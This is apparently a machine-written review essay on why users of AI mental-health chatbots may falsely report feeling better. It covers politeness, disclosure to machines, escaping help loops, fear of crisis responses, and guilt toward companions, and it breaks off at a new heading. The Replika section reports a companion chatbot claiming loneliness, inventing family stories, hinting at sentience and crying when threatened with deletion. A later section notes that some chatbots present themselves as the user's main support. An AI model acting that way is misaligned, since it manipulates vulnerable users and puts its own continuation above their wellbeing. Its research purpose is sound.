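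People may be less polite to AI than they think. In a survey of 1,028 American and British adults reported in Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants*, more than 55% said they were consistently polite to AI. But *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which classified users' tone in 250,000 conversations, found that 81.5% were blunt, only 5.6% were polite, and 0.4% were deferential. The figures do not strictly conflict, since they come from different people and the second set counts conversations rather than people. Still, survey respondents may have overstated their politeness to make a good impression.

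None of this shows that users are frank when a chatbot asks how it did. A person who types "shorter" to get a paragraph trimmed is being blunt but isn't judging anyone's efforts. In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), users' thanks typically came in the last message and became more frequent up to the fourth turn. Courtesy may fade over a long task and still return at the end of the conversation, when an AI support system is most likely to ask whether the user feels better.

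### Why "I feel better" is also a verdict on the help

All of these studies asked people about a machine or an interview, or looked at how people wrote, but an AI support system often asks users about themselves. No one has directly measured how much politeness carries over from "you were helpful" to "I feel better," so any argument that it does must rest on how the question works in conversation.

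When an AI support system asks "Do you feel better?", a "no" also reflects on its help, as it would with a therapist, especially if the question comes straight after a breathing exercise. Saying "no" to a friend who phones the next morning would not imply the same criticism. A user who would soften "that was useless" therefore has the same reason to soften "I feel just as bad."

In a conversation, a user can be both polite and honest by saying, "You've been kind, but I still feel awful." A mood slider from 1 to 10 has no place for the compliment, so the user can be polite only by reporting a better mood. If politeness affects self-reports, it should affect single ratings more than open answers.

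The wording of the question should matter too. "Was this chat helpful?" is only about the help, while users answering "Do you feel better?" judge the help and report a feeling at the same time. The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire doesn't mention the help, so politeness should affect its answers least. Politeness affects them more if the chatbot presents the questionnaire as a check on whether the sessions are working.

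Questions about mood can also threaten the user's face. Bowman, Cooney and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring How Politeness Impacts the User Experience of Chatbots*, argue that mental health is so sensitive and stigmatized that talking about it can affect a person's sense of self-worth. Answering "I'm fine, thanks" protects the user from looking weak and the chatbot from looking useless, so no one can tell from the answer which of the two the user intended.

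Bowman and colleagues had 39 people try three prototype chatbots for logging their mood. The one that used polite, personal language came across as caring, which many participants found supportive, though some distrusted it. The CASA experiments found that people are polite in return when a computer is polite to them. If that holds for chatbots, people may give less candid answers to the warm designs that many users prefer.

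Politeness may distort users' reports of their own mood less than their reviews of a computer tutor. A user loses nothing by calling a computer "warm" when it wasn't, but someone who falsely reports feeling better may lose help they still want, because the chatbot may treat the report as true and move on. People also know more about their own mood than about the quality of a lesson, so they are more likely to notice when they give a false answer.

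Heyselaar's replication leaves open an effect of up to about a third of a standard deviation. As a rough estimate, that would be just under two points on the PHQ-9 if politeness carried over in full and scores varied as much as in Wang and colleagues' sample. The original Stanford effect would be about eight points, more than most treatments could achieve. The smaller figure is more believable, but it comes from a study of a desktop computer with almost none of Nass's cues and may be too low for a chatbot with most of them.

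## Whether people are more honest with a machine than with a person

People may be more polite to a chatbot than they were to old desktop computers, but they could also be more honest with it than with a therapist. A machine cannot think less of anyone, and if users believe that, they should be less likely to hide how bad they feel from an AI support system than from a human helper.

Many users say they confide in a chatbot because they can be more honest with it than with a person. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 177 Reddit posts and 9,924 comments from ChatGPT's first year. Some users had stopped confiding in friends and family who criticized them. One held back in therapy for fear of what the therapist might think or report, but felt able to tell ChatGPT everything. Another turned to it after a frustrating therapy session because,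 in the researchers' rewording, "I can't really think about anyone else's feelings." This user wanted to avoid having to be polite as well as being judged.

Users of Wysa, a therapy app, describe a similar relief. Malik, Ambrose and Sinha (2022), in *Evaluating User Feedback for an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled, Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Mental Health*, examined 7,929 Google Play reviews, 201 of which praised the "no-judgment space." One reviewer described feeling guilty about talking at length to a therapist, but not to Wysa. Those 201 reviews are only 2.5% of the total, but nobody had asked the reviewers about judgment, so others may have felt the same without mentioning it. Wysa staff co-wrote the analysis.

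People can feel free to talk and still not tell the truth, and those who didn't feel free had less reason to write about it. Experiments give better evidence because they can change what people believe about the listener while keeping everything else the same.

### One interviewer with two labels

In *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues did this with an animated woman on a screen. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for spoken interviews with her. She began with small talk, moved on to symptoms ("How easy is it for you to get a good night's sleep?") and finished with cheerful questions, such as what the person was most proud of. She also nodded and offered sympathy.

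The researchers told some participants that software ran the character. They told the others that a colleague in another room was controlling her like a puppet and could see and hear them. Regardless of what participants had been told, software ran some of the interviews and a person ran the rest.

After exclusions, 154 people remained, half with each label. Those who believed the character was automated reported less fear that she was judging them (an average of 16.5 against 18.6). They also scored lower on a standard measure of impression management (56.3 against 59.8), which identifies people who describe themselves in implausibly good terms. The difference in impression management was 0.37 standard deviations. For fear of judgment, the paper reports an effect of 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and test statistic give about 0.39. Who was actually running the character made no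 difference to either score. The label did not significantly change self-deception, which doesn't depend on an audience.

The effects are modest, and the researchers had dropped everyone who didn't believe the label. People who doubt that a character is automated may differ from people who doubt that it has a human operator, so the two groups may no longer have been equivalent. Both outcomes were questionnaire scores, which don't show what anyone admitted in the interview. But Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) note in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* that people who thought the character was automated also disclosed more personal details.

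If fear of judgment holds people back, the benefit of talking to a machine should be greatest for those who fear judgment most. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* (2010) supports this, concluding that virtual humans can get socially anxious people to disclose more than human interviewers can.

Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, gave 40 psychology students a mock job interview, telling half that the interviewer was human and half that it was a computer. Every student heard the same recording of a man's voice, distorted so that it could pass for a person on a bad connection or for a computer. A hidden camera showed that the "human" group smiled during 13% of the questions and the "computer" group during 8%. They talked to fill silences during 47% and 28% of the questions, respectively. These differences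 are large, about 0.7 standard deviations for smiling and 0.9 for filling silences, but imprecise because each group had only 20 students.

The students had not enjoyed the "human" interview any more than the computer one, so Aharoni and Fridlund interpret the smiles as efforts to engage and appease the interviewer. The students smiled even though many of them doubted that he was human.

*Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003) used a less personal task. In the study, 130 students discussed by text which items would help them survive in a desert, and all received scripted replies. Students who thought they were writing to another student averaged 35 words per comment, compared with 28 for those who thought they were writing to a program. They also averaged 11.9 remarks about the relationship, such as compliments, agreement or the occasional hostile comment, compared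 with 2.8. If people put so much less effort into relating to a computer, they may also feel less need to tell it that it helped.

### Computers, paper and interviewers

Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, pooled 39 studies published between 1969 and 1994. People disclosed more on a computer than when asked in other ways, by an average of 0.33 standard deviations. The gap was 0.62 compared with face-to-face interviews but only 0.20 compared with paper forms. If the same effects applied to the PHQ-9, and scores varied as much as in Wang and colleagues' sample, the gap would be about three points for interviews and one point for paper forms.

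Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from removing the interviewer, which a paper questionnaire also does. The computer's advantage was greater for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16), and greater for medical and psychiatric patients than for students or other adults. This is encouraging for AI support systems, because their users are often distressed and answering sensitive questions.

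But the advantage shrank over time, from an average of 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to a significantly lower one in those from 1992 to 1994, although it had not disappeared. People may have become less impressed by computers, or more aware of the risks of confiding in them. Weisband and Kiesler also point out that early programs often didn't let people go back and change an answer, so some of the extra disclosure may have been accidental. Six of the 39 studies had unusual results, and the average without them was 0.21.

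It is hard to know which of these comparisons applies to a chatbot, because it is a computer program but asks follow-up questions and expresses sympathy, as an interviewer would.

### When the machine seems more human

If people are candid with computers because no one seems to be there, they should be less candid when a computer seems more human. Lee Sproull and colleagues found something like this in an experiment in the 1990s. People in a career counseling interview presented themselves more favorably to a talking face on a screen than to plain text.

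In *Social Presence in Web Surveys*, Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger looked for the same effect in a much larger group. They randomly assigned 3,047 people to versions of an online survey about drinking, drugs, diet and other personal matters. Some versions showed a photograph of one of the researchers with a friendly greeting, and others showed a logo. Some addressed people by name and reminded them of earlier answers, while others used impersonal language.

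The chattier versions of the survey did not make people noticeably more guarded. Out of seven embarrassing admissions, people made an average of 3.30 in the chattier versions and 3.27 in the impersonal ones, and their impression management scores were also nearly the same. Tourangeau and colleagues suggest that students in laboratory experiments look for clues to what the experiment is about, as Orne described, while people filling in a survey at home do not. The cues were also weak, since a photograph and a few friendly sentences are much less like a person than a chatbot that can hold a conversation.

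In *Validity of Chatbot Use for Mental Health Assessment*, Schick, Feine and colleagues (2022) asked 146 young adults in Germany the same questions about distress and drinking three times, once on paper, once on a web form and once through an actual chatbot, in varying order. The chatbot had a human-like icon, made small talk and showed three moving dots while it "typed."

| Average score | Paper | Web form | Chatbot |
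|---|---|---|---|
| Distress in the past month (10 to 50) | 19.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| Symptoms in the past week | 11.5 | 11.6 | 11.1 |
| Alcohol use | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Social presence (1 to 7) | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

People felt more social presence with the chatbot but reported no less distress to it, apart from small differences that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also told about half the participants that someone would review their answers immediately and might follow up. This should have encouraged them to mask their distress, but it made no significant difference. That group reported average monthly distress of 20.0 to the chatbot, compared with 19.4 for the other group.

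This is the most direct evidence that a chatbot can ask about distress without making people hide it, but the study's participants and design made a difference between methods less likely to appear. The participants were mostly students with moderate distress, so they had less to hide than many people who seek help. They also answered the same questions three times, with breaks of about a minute, and may have remembered their answers or wanted to be consistent. Schick and colleagues checked this by comparing only the first method each person used, and again found no difference. But this comparison had only about 49 people per method, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation.

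The chatbot also wasn't very human. Its average score for social presence was 2.7, well below the middle of the scale, and it responded to any small talk by repeating its last question. Schick and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots that conversed well or looked more human drew more socially desirable answers to sensitive questions than ordinary forms did, while less conversational chatbots did not. Chatbots built on language models converse far better than the one in this experiment, so the experiment's reassuring result may not apply to them.

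Other studies suggest that human-like features make people more open. In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (2023), people disclosed more to a chatbot with a human-looking picture than to one with a less human picture or none. The researchers had expected people to disclose most to the chatbot that looked only slightly human. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a small experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues, in which 22 adults each talked with two identical chatbots about matters such as work and health. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. People wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, though most suspected that both were chatbots.

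Length is a poor measure of honesty, though. Shechtman and Horowitz's students wrote 25% more to a supposed person even when the subject was flashlights and compasses. A short reply to a person can seem rude, which may also be why people wrote more to Sam. A user can write a long, personal message and still leave out how bad last night was. Everyone in the experiment met both Sam and D12, so they may also have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

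How close people feel to a chatbot also depends on whether they think it is human. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people exchanged personal questions and answers online with a partner whose replies had been written in advance by humans or by a language model. In the more emotional conversations, the model's replies created more closeness than the human ones, but only when people thought a human had written them. Knowing that a listener is a machine may therefore limit both the wish to spare its feelings and the fear of its judgment.

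All of these encounters were brief, and candor may change with time. Gratch and colleagues cite a study by Laura Vardoulakis in which patients gave more socially desirable answers as they kept using a virtual human, but fewer as they kept using a text-based system. If that is typical, people would mask their problems more over time with the virtual human, so their reports would overstate how much they had improved. They would mask less over time with the text system, so their reports would understate their improvement.

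### Who else may read the answers

A person who trusts the machine may still worry about the people behind it. In Gratch and colleagues' experiment, the label "human-operated" meant that someone was watching, and participants mentioned this unprompted. One participant said they would have said "a lot more stuff" if no one had been in the other room.

Being identifiable can matter more than how friendly the interviewer is. American service members returning from deployment fill in an official health questionnaire, and the answers go on their military record, where signs of a mental health problem could affect their careers. Lucas and colleagues cite a study in which service members reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms when the same questionnaire was anonymous, a much bigger change than anyone has found by relabeling an interviewer.

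Lucas and colleagues then tested whether service members would disclose more to a virtual interviewer than on an anonymous form. They analyzed the answers of 24 National Guard members who had just spent a year in Afghanistan. The members reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to the virtual interviewer than on either the official form or an anonymous computer form. The comparison with the anonymous form is less convincing, because the interviewer always came after it and worded the questions slightly differently. In a second, larger group that included veterans, the effect was similar but not statistically significant.

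Users of general assistants seem to want privacy mainly from people they know, but some also worry about the company. One Reddit user in Jung and colleagues' study pointed out that therapists must follow confidentiality rules, while ChatGPT offered no clear assurance. Others described how they protected their privacy. One kept to general terms and focused on the negative feelings. Another presented the problem as a "story" about someone with a made-up name, or pretended to be the therapist of a person with the same troubles.

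Users who keep to general terms leave out facts but still report their feelings, so they aren't masking. This can make the help worse, since the chatbot has less information about the problem, but it needn't distort a mood score. Inventing a character makes improvement harder to measure. A user who has spent half an hour describing "Anna's" panic attacks has not reported any distress of her own, so there is nothing to compare with a later "I feel fine."

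Remembering past conversations may also make a chatbot feel less private. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) compared a chatbot presented as a stranger with one presented as familiar. People felt anonymous and less judged with the stranger. The familiar one sometimes felt intrusive, unless it had first built rapport by asking for low-risk facts. However, the most anonymous design would have no earlier conversation to compare a user's mood with.

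Users' knowledge of who will read their answers probably matters more than whether software asks the questions. An app that forwards its scores to a clinician, or that an employer provides, is more like the character with a colleague behind her than the automated one. Schick and colleagues' participants didn't become more guarded when they expected a review, but they were healthy students with little reason to fear one.

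### Admitting a problem and saying that the help failed

Most of these studies asked people to admit something about themselves, such as a symptom, a fear or drug use. A machine can plausibly ease the shame and fear that make people hide such things. But "No, I don't feel better" is also a criticism of the help, and people can soften criticism without feeling any shame. The Stanford students were polite to a computer tutor even though they had nothing embarrassing to admit.

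A user could therefore be more honest with a chatbot about her panic attacks than about the breathing exercise it suggested for them. Schick and colleagues could not have detected this difference, because their chatbot asked questions but gave no help for users to judge.

Gratch and colleagues came a little closer to testing this by asking participants to rate how usable the virtual interviewer was. Participants gave lower ratings when software was actually running it than when a person was (67.2 against 73.9, or 0.52 standard deviations). The researchers attribute this to the software's mistakes, so people were evidently willing to mark a machine down for performing badly. Participants also rated the system slightly lower when they thought a person was operating it, though this difference could be due to chance. If they had been trying to spare the operator's feelings, they would have rated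 it higher. But they gave these ratings on a questionnaire after the interview, and the virtual interviewer never asked them how she had done.

Aharoni and Fridlund's students smiled more at the "human" interviewer but didn't rate him significantly higher on a form the experimenter handed them afterward. The study had too few students to rule out a difference in the ratings. Still, the mismatch suggests that people may be polite mainly during the conversation itself, which is when an AI support system often asks whether they feel better.

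People also criticize chatbots freely in public. Of the Wysa reviews, 251 gave the app fewer than three stars, and the most common complaints were that it repeated itself and failed to understand. But these users were writing on an app store, and may have been less critical when talking to the chatbot itself.

Even if people are more honest with a machine overall, their reported improvement can be less accurate. Suppose a woman's true PHQ-9 score falls from 16 to 14. With a therapist she hides four points at the start, out of shame. By the end she is less ashamed but wants to spare the therapist's feelings, so she still hides four. She reports 12 and then 10, which correctly shows a two-point improvement. With a chatbot she feels little shame and hides only one point at the start, but at the end she hides three to be polite. She reports 15 and then 11. Both scores are more accurate than the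 ones she gave the therapist, but her reported improvement is twice the real one.

Changing the listener between readings can be even worse. If she answers the chatbot at the start and a clinician at the end, and hides four points from the clinician, she reports 15 and then 10. That five-point fall would count as a clinically important improvement, but three of the points would come from the change of listener.

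## Saying "better" to end the conversation or avoid an unwanted response

Politeness, shame and fear of judgment all depend on how a user sees the listener. But a user may also say "better" because she has had enough and wants to leave. This can happen with any chatbot that responds to "no" with more help:

1. The chatbot leads the user through an exercise and asks whether it helped.
2. She answers "no," so it starts another exercise and asks again.
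3. She answers "better," and it congratulates her and ends the session.
4. Next time, she remembers which answer got her out and gives it sooner.

When saying "better" ends an unwanted conversation, users may learn to say it again. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, which means that people repeat whatever made something unpleasant stop. If an app compares users' answers at the start and end of a conversation, and only the last answer is false, the whole exaggeration counts as improvement. The app's success rate could then rise for weeks just because users were learning to say "better" in order to leave.

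Matt, a writer who tried four chatbots over two weeks, describes doing this in Pulse's *Do Therapy Apps Work?* The article quotes a therapist who advises *Men's Health*, so it probably first appeared in that magazine. Matt told the therapy app Wysa that he was worried about work and relationships, and it took him through a long series of leading questions and motivational GIFs. When it asked how he felt, he wanted to write "annoyed" but "was eager to be done with the exchange." He said he felt better, and Wysa replied, "You have successfully broken the negative cycle!"

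A user review on Product Hunt, a site where people discuss new apps, describes a similar loop. Wysa had helped the reviewer but didn't recognize this when they said so, and it kept trying to help until they used the word "better." They suggested adding a "better" button. This reviewer was telling the truth, but the same word would have ended the loop for someone who felt no better.

These are only two anecdotes, apparently from a time when Wysa relied heavily on predefined answers. A chatbot built on a language model should recognize many more ways of saying "that helped" or "I want to stop."

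No one seems to have counted how often users do what Matt did. The large studies of app reviews focus on other problems. *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps* (Haque and Rubya, 2023) analyzed 6,245 reviews of ten apps and found that users lost interest when chatbots gave improper responses or made wrong assumptions about them. *Thematic Analysis on User Reviews for Depression and Anxiety Chatbot Apps* (Ahmed, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) collected 205,581 reviews of 11 apps and found that the main complaints were about usability, updates, privacy and uncreative conversations. Reviews are a poor source anyway, because someone who gave a false answer to save two minutes is unlikely to write about it.

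### When a false "better" is worth it

A simple rule describes the user's choice. She has a reason to say "better" falsely when

k·c + r·p > h·v

The left side is what an honest "no" would cost her, and the right side is what she might gain from it:

- k is the number of extra turns that "no" leads to, and c is the cost of each one.
- r is the chance that "no" sets off a response she doesn't want, such as a call to her parents, and p is how bad that would be.
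- h is the chance that further help works, and v is what it would be worth to her.

Suppose a user doesn't feel better, and saying so would lead to eight more turns but no risk of an unwanted response. Each turn takes one unit of effort. She thinks another exercise has a 20% chance of helping, and relief would be worth 20 units of effort to her. Answering honestly would take 8 units for an expected gain of 4, so she says "better."

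Now give her a "stop here" button that works whatever she has answered. The extra turns fall to zero, the cost of honesty is 0 instead of 8, and she has no reason to mask. (If she uses the button she also gives up the chance of further help, but 0 is still not greater than 0.)

In this example, she starts to mask when answering "no" leads to more than four extra turns. If the exercises keep failing, that limit drops. After two useless ones, she might put the chance of success at 10%, which lowers the limit to two turns. The users with the most reason to say the help worked are therefore often those it didn't help. Tiredness also lowers the limit because it makes each turn harder.

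Users may say "better" to end a conversation even though they could simply close the app, as Matt could have put his phone away. Closing the app can have small drawbacks. It may return to the same exercise next time, or leaving a question unanswered may feel rude. Some users surely do just leave, and if an app records only completed check-ins, their "no" is missing from its results.

The rule also assumes that people don't mind lying. Someone who dislikes giving a false answer would put up with a few more turns to avoid it, and users don't make this calculation during a late-night conversation. The rule is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting what one person will say.

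### When an honest answer could bring a crisis response

If a user is having suicidal thoughts, the unwanted response can matter far more than the extra turns. Suppose she thinks an honest answer has a 10% chance of bringing the police to her door, which she would count as a harm of 200 points. Help is also worth more to her now, say 50 points, with the same 20% chance of working. With two extra turns at 1 point of harm each, honesty has an expected harm of 22 points and an expected benefit of 10, so she says she is better. A stop button would remove only the 2 points of harm from the extra turns, so she would still say it. Her estimate of the risk may be wrong, but she will act on it anyway.

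Fear of consequences such as involuntary hospitalization is a common reason for hiding suicidal thoughts from therapists, and similar fears lead some people to chatbots. For *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About one in five (21.3%) had turned to it partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant said that if they were hospitalized, nobody would be there to look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's.

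The survey also asked people to rank six ways a chatbot might respond to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. The researchers scored how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a handoff to a human over replies that continued the conversation. The average score was +1.30 among people who had not had suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk. The people most likely to receive a crisis response had the weakest preference for it, though they did not clearly prefer continuing the conversation either.

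Interviews suggest that a crisis response may make users less candid. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who used chatbots for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. One user was wary of 988, the American crisis line, because it had once checked her location and calls can lead to police visits. Another had been talking about alcohol and aging when the chatbot said it couldn't give medical advice. After that, he no longer felt anonymous and wondered what would happen to the information he had shared.

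One of the professionals said that after she has had to report clients' suicidal intent, they often think, "Now, I'm not going to tell you anything." She can try to repair the relationship, but she doubted that a chatbot could. Users can also switch chatbots immediately, an option therapy clients rarely have. One participant moved from ChatGPT to Gemini after ChatGPT refused to discuss certain topics.

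This evidence shows a motive for hiding suicidal thoughts from a chatbot, but no study seems to have measured how often people soften or leave out such thoughts to avoid a hotline message, a blocked chat or an alert to their family.

### How hard it is to get out of a referral

There is now good evidence on how many extra turns a user faces after mentioning suicidal thoughts. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each opened with a statement about suicide. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user refused, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The scripted user then asked to change the subject and moved on to medieval history.

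Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending it through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In the earlier example, where four turns was the limit, a user would have almost no reason to take back what she said to Claude, but plenty of reason with Gemini. Changing the subject often didn't stop the referrals either. After the switch to medieval history, 54% of all conversations included another one, as did 99% of those with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

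A user who wants to keep talking to a very persistent chatbot but won't call a hotline could still try saying "I didn't mean it." The script didn't include that reply, so the audit doesn't show whether it works.

Chatbots responded more mildly to milder statements. When the script included an intention to act rather than a passive wish to be dead, they persisted through 1.26 more refusals on average, and the odds of another referral after the change of subject were about ten times as high. This makes clinical sense, but it also lets users shorten the response by playing down how bad things are.

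If chatbots persisted less, users would have less incentive to mask, but this has its own risks. Nepal and colleagues argue that dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify, and the chatbots that gave up soonest were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five product lines where the researchers compared two versions, the newer one persisted less.

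Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* reports tests from early 2026 in which researchers posed as children and teenagers. When they mentioned self-harm or suicide, Wysa offered several replies, including "You misunderstood." Choosing it ended the crisis pathway without further assessment, and the conversation moved on. Apps that responded by ending the session had a different weakness, because a user could immediately open a new chat and would by then know what to leave out.

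When testers simulated a crisis on Alongside and Sonar, two apps that schools provide, a real person phoned the guardian listed on the account within 15 minutes. Common Sense Media thinks all such apps should meet this standard. The call may well make a teenager in serious danger safer, but one who is terrified of her parents finding out is now almost certain to get a response she doesn't want, and she may say nothing next time. Alongside tells students exactly what it will share with the school counselor and lets them add a message, which might make the consequences less frightening. The testers were researchers playing students, so the tests can't show whether real students become more guarded.

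### Whether crisis responses help

Chatbot companies have both legal and clinical reasons to refer people to crisis services. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to do so when users express suicidal thoughts. Most of the professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed also supported referrals, mainly because they thought a chatbot's own replies were too unpredictable in a crisis. Outsiders can see little of how companies weigh these reasons, and the researchers worry that the law encourages standard messages that are easy to defend but barely tailored to the person's circumstances.

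There is only weak evidence that a chatbot's helpline suggestions lead people to get help. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) cites earlier research showing that helplines are effective for people who use them. But none of the 53 people in its survey, all of whom had turned to AI during a mental health crisis, reported contacting a helpline afterward, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested it. One said the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline," which added to their distress, and they eventually went to sleep. Only four of the 53 were actively suicidal, so a helpline may not have been what most of them needed. About 60% took another useful step, such as talking to a friend, seeking professional care or using a coping skill.

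Varadarajan and colleagues found that 89% of their participants had received a suggestion to seek professional or crisis support. Those who received it more often were not detectably more likely to contact a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86), though the interval is wide enough to include a worthwhile effect. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds that participants contacted someone they trusted. These are correlations based on people's memories of the past year.

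Repeating the same message may make things worse. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeated a refusal word for word, users escalated or stopped interacting. Asking why someone doesn't want help might work better, since the answer could reveal a fear the chatbot can address. But in the audit by Nepal and colleagues, only 173 (2%) of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help included a question about what was stopping the user from seeking it.

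People can also later appreciate a response they resented. One user told Tang and colleagues that "ChatGPT did the right thing" by telling him to seek help, although the advice made him angry and sad at the time. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center, which made the advice easier to follow.

### Buttons with no neutral answer

Many therapy apps let users choose from a few fixed replies instead of typing. If an app offers only "I feel better" and "Let's try something else," a user who feels the same and wants to stop has no honest option.

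Suppose 100 people finish a breathing exercise. Thirty feel better, 50 feel the same and 20 feel worse. If 30 of the 50 who feel the same press "I feel better" because they want to leave, the app records 60 improvements instead of 30. A third button, "No change, and I'd like to stop," would let those people leave without giving a false answer. These numbers are invented, and the size of the effect in real apps is unclear.

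### Questionnaires that people answer too often

People who fill in the same questionnaire repeatedly could also learn to answer quickly and choose low scores. On the PHQ-9, "not at all" is the first option for every symptom, so someone who taps the first answer nine times scores 0. If high scores lead to follow-up questions or an alert, low answers are the quickest way to finish.

Boredom alone doesn't necessarily lower scores, though. A tired user might repeat yesterday's answers, which would hide a recovery as well as a decline.

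Yun, Arjmand and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Interviews by a Virtual Agent*, tested whether varying the questions helps. An animated character asked participants eight questions about depression every day for two weeks. One group always heard the same wording, a second heard questions reworded by a language model, and a third heard reworded questions plus jokes and small talk. On day 15, everyone filled in the PHQ-8, a version of the PHQ-9 without the item on death and self-harm.

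People found the reworded questions less repetitive, but daily scores tracked the PHQ-8 consistently in all three groups, so hearing the same words every day didn't seem to make answers less accurate. However, this comparison could miss a general drift toward low answers, because two sets of scores can still track each other if everyone lowers their answers by the same amount. The researchers also removed reworded questions that might touch on suicide, so participants had little reason to worry about triggering a crisis response.

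Tired people may be more likely to stop answering than to answer falsely. Yun and colleagues cite completion rates as low as 48% for repeated health questionnaires. They also cite an earlier study in which people who had a longer first session with a virtual interviewer later completed fewer questionnaires. The missing answers may be from the times when people felt worst, as with the Norwegian patient who skipped the form when she felt particularly bad.

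## Hiding distress to protect a relationship with a chatbot

Some users of companion chatbots may say they feel better because they care a great deal about how the chatbot will react, unlike users who say it to get away from a chatbot. Over weeks or months, a user can come to feel that the chatbot has needs, that she is responsible for meeting them, and that her bad news hurts it. Clients spare their therapists' feelings, and students were polite to a computer they had used only once, but a companion chatbot's user also has a relationship she could lose.

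Much of the evidence comes from Replika, a companion app launched in 2017 whose users name a character and can treat it as a friend, partner or mentor. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) searched Replika's Reddit forum for words such as "depression," "lonely" and "therapist." They analyzed 582 posts that 500 users wrote between June 2017 and April 2021. More posts described negative or potentially harmful experiences (218) than positive ones (144).

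Replika often told users that it was lonely and had missed them. It made up stories about its family and health, asked for support, and gave answers like "I might be" when users asked whether it was sentient. Some users responded with what the researchers call role-taking, or considering a partner's perspective when weighing one's own wishes and needs. One user felt guilty for not chatting enough and imagined their Replika sitting by her phone, waiting. Another told their Replika that they planned to delete it, and it "began to cry." The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to deal with the guilt.

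Users could feel this way without believing that Replika was a person. One wrote both that "she's not real" and that the two of them "really" loved each other. In Science Friday's *What Does It Mean To Have A Chatbot Companion?* (2025), the psychologist Rose Guingrich said that people who know a chatbot has no emotions still tend to implicitly perceive emotions in it. Some of her participants felt bad about leaving a chatbot hanging after it said "I miss you." She said this guilt depends on whether people see the chatbot as having emotions or as just a tool.

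Users could also feel guilty about their own distress. Some Replikas said they were depressed or anxious, and many users thought the software mirrored what they put into it, so people with mental health conditions worried that they had passed on their problems. One felt "extreme guilt" for being negative and "raising" a depressed Replika, but couldn't delete it because it was their best friend. When another user's Replika said it was empty inside, the user did everything they could to let her know she was loved. Laestadius and colleagues conclude that some users put their Replika's well-being above their own.

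This could lead to masking. Suppose a woman tells her companion that she can't get out of bed, and it replies that it feels hopeless too. She seems to have hurt it. The next day she says she is much better and it replies cheerfully, so hiding her distress seems to have helped.

### From guilt to a false answer

The Replika posts show that users felt guilty, but Laestadius and colleagues do not report anyone telling a Replika that they felt better when they didn't, so the step from guilt to false reports of improvement is an inference. Most of the guilt was about neglecting or deleting the chatbot, which has little to do with how users described their moods. The user who regretted "raising" a depressed Replika comes closest, but that person had evidently been open about feeling bad. They might have become more cheerful afterward, apologized, or just gone on feeling guilty.

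Most of the posts also capture only one point in time, so they can't show whether people became more guarded as the relationship developed. People who post about mental health on a Replika forum are probably more involved with the app than most users, and the software was much less capable than today's chatbots.

Guilt can also keep people away from a chatbot. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who realized that the chatbot's existence depended on their visits and worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk to it. When they wrote the post, they hadn't spoken to it for about a day because they had trouble "looking my AI in the eyes." An app's records would show a gap for that day rather than a false report of feeling fine.

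Knox and colleagues list a "propensity to engender protectiveness" among the harmful traits of AI companions. They present their account of the causes and harms of such traits as hypotheses for others to test.

Guilt adds a cost to the rule for when a user has a reason to say "better" falsely:

k·c + r·p + g > h·v

Here g is how bad she would feel about burdening the chatbot. As before, k·c is the burden of extra turns, r·p is the risk of an unwanted response, and h·v is the expected benefit of more help. Suppose honesty would bring no extra turns and no crisis response. More help has a 20% chance of working and would be worth 20 units to her if it worked, so its expected benefit is 4. If g is 5, she has a reason to mask, even with a "stop here" button.

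But a close bond can also make comfort more valuable. If relief from this companion would be worth 40 units to her, the expected benefit rises to 8 and she has a reason to be honest.

If guilt leads users to hide more distress as they grow attached to a chatbot, their self-reports become less accurate over time. For example, a user might have a true PHQ-9 score of 15 in both January and June. In January she barely knows the chatbot and reports 15. By June she wants to avoid worrying it and reports 10, which looks like a clinically important improvement. Long-term users would probably be the most affected, since people who never formed a bond are more likely to have stopped using the chatbot.

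### Avoiding topics to keep the relationship stable

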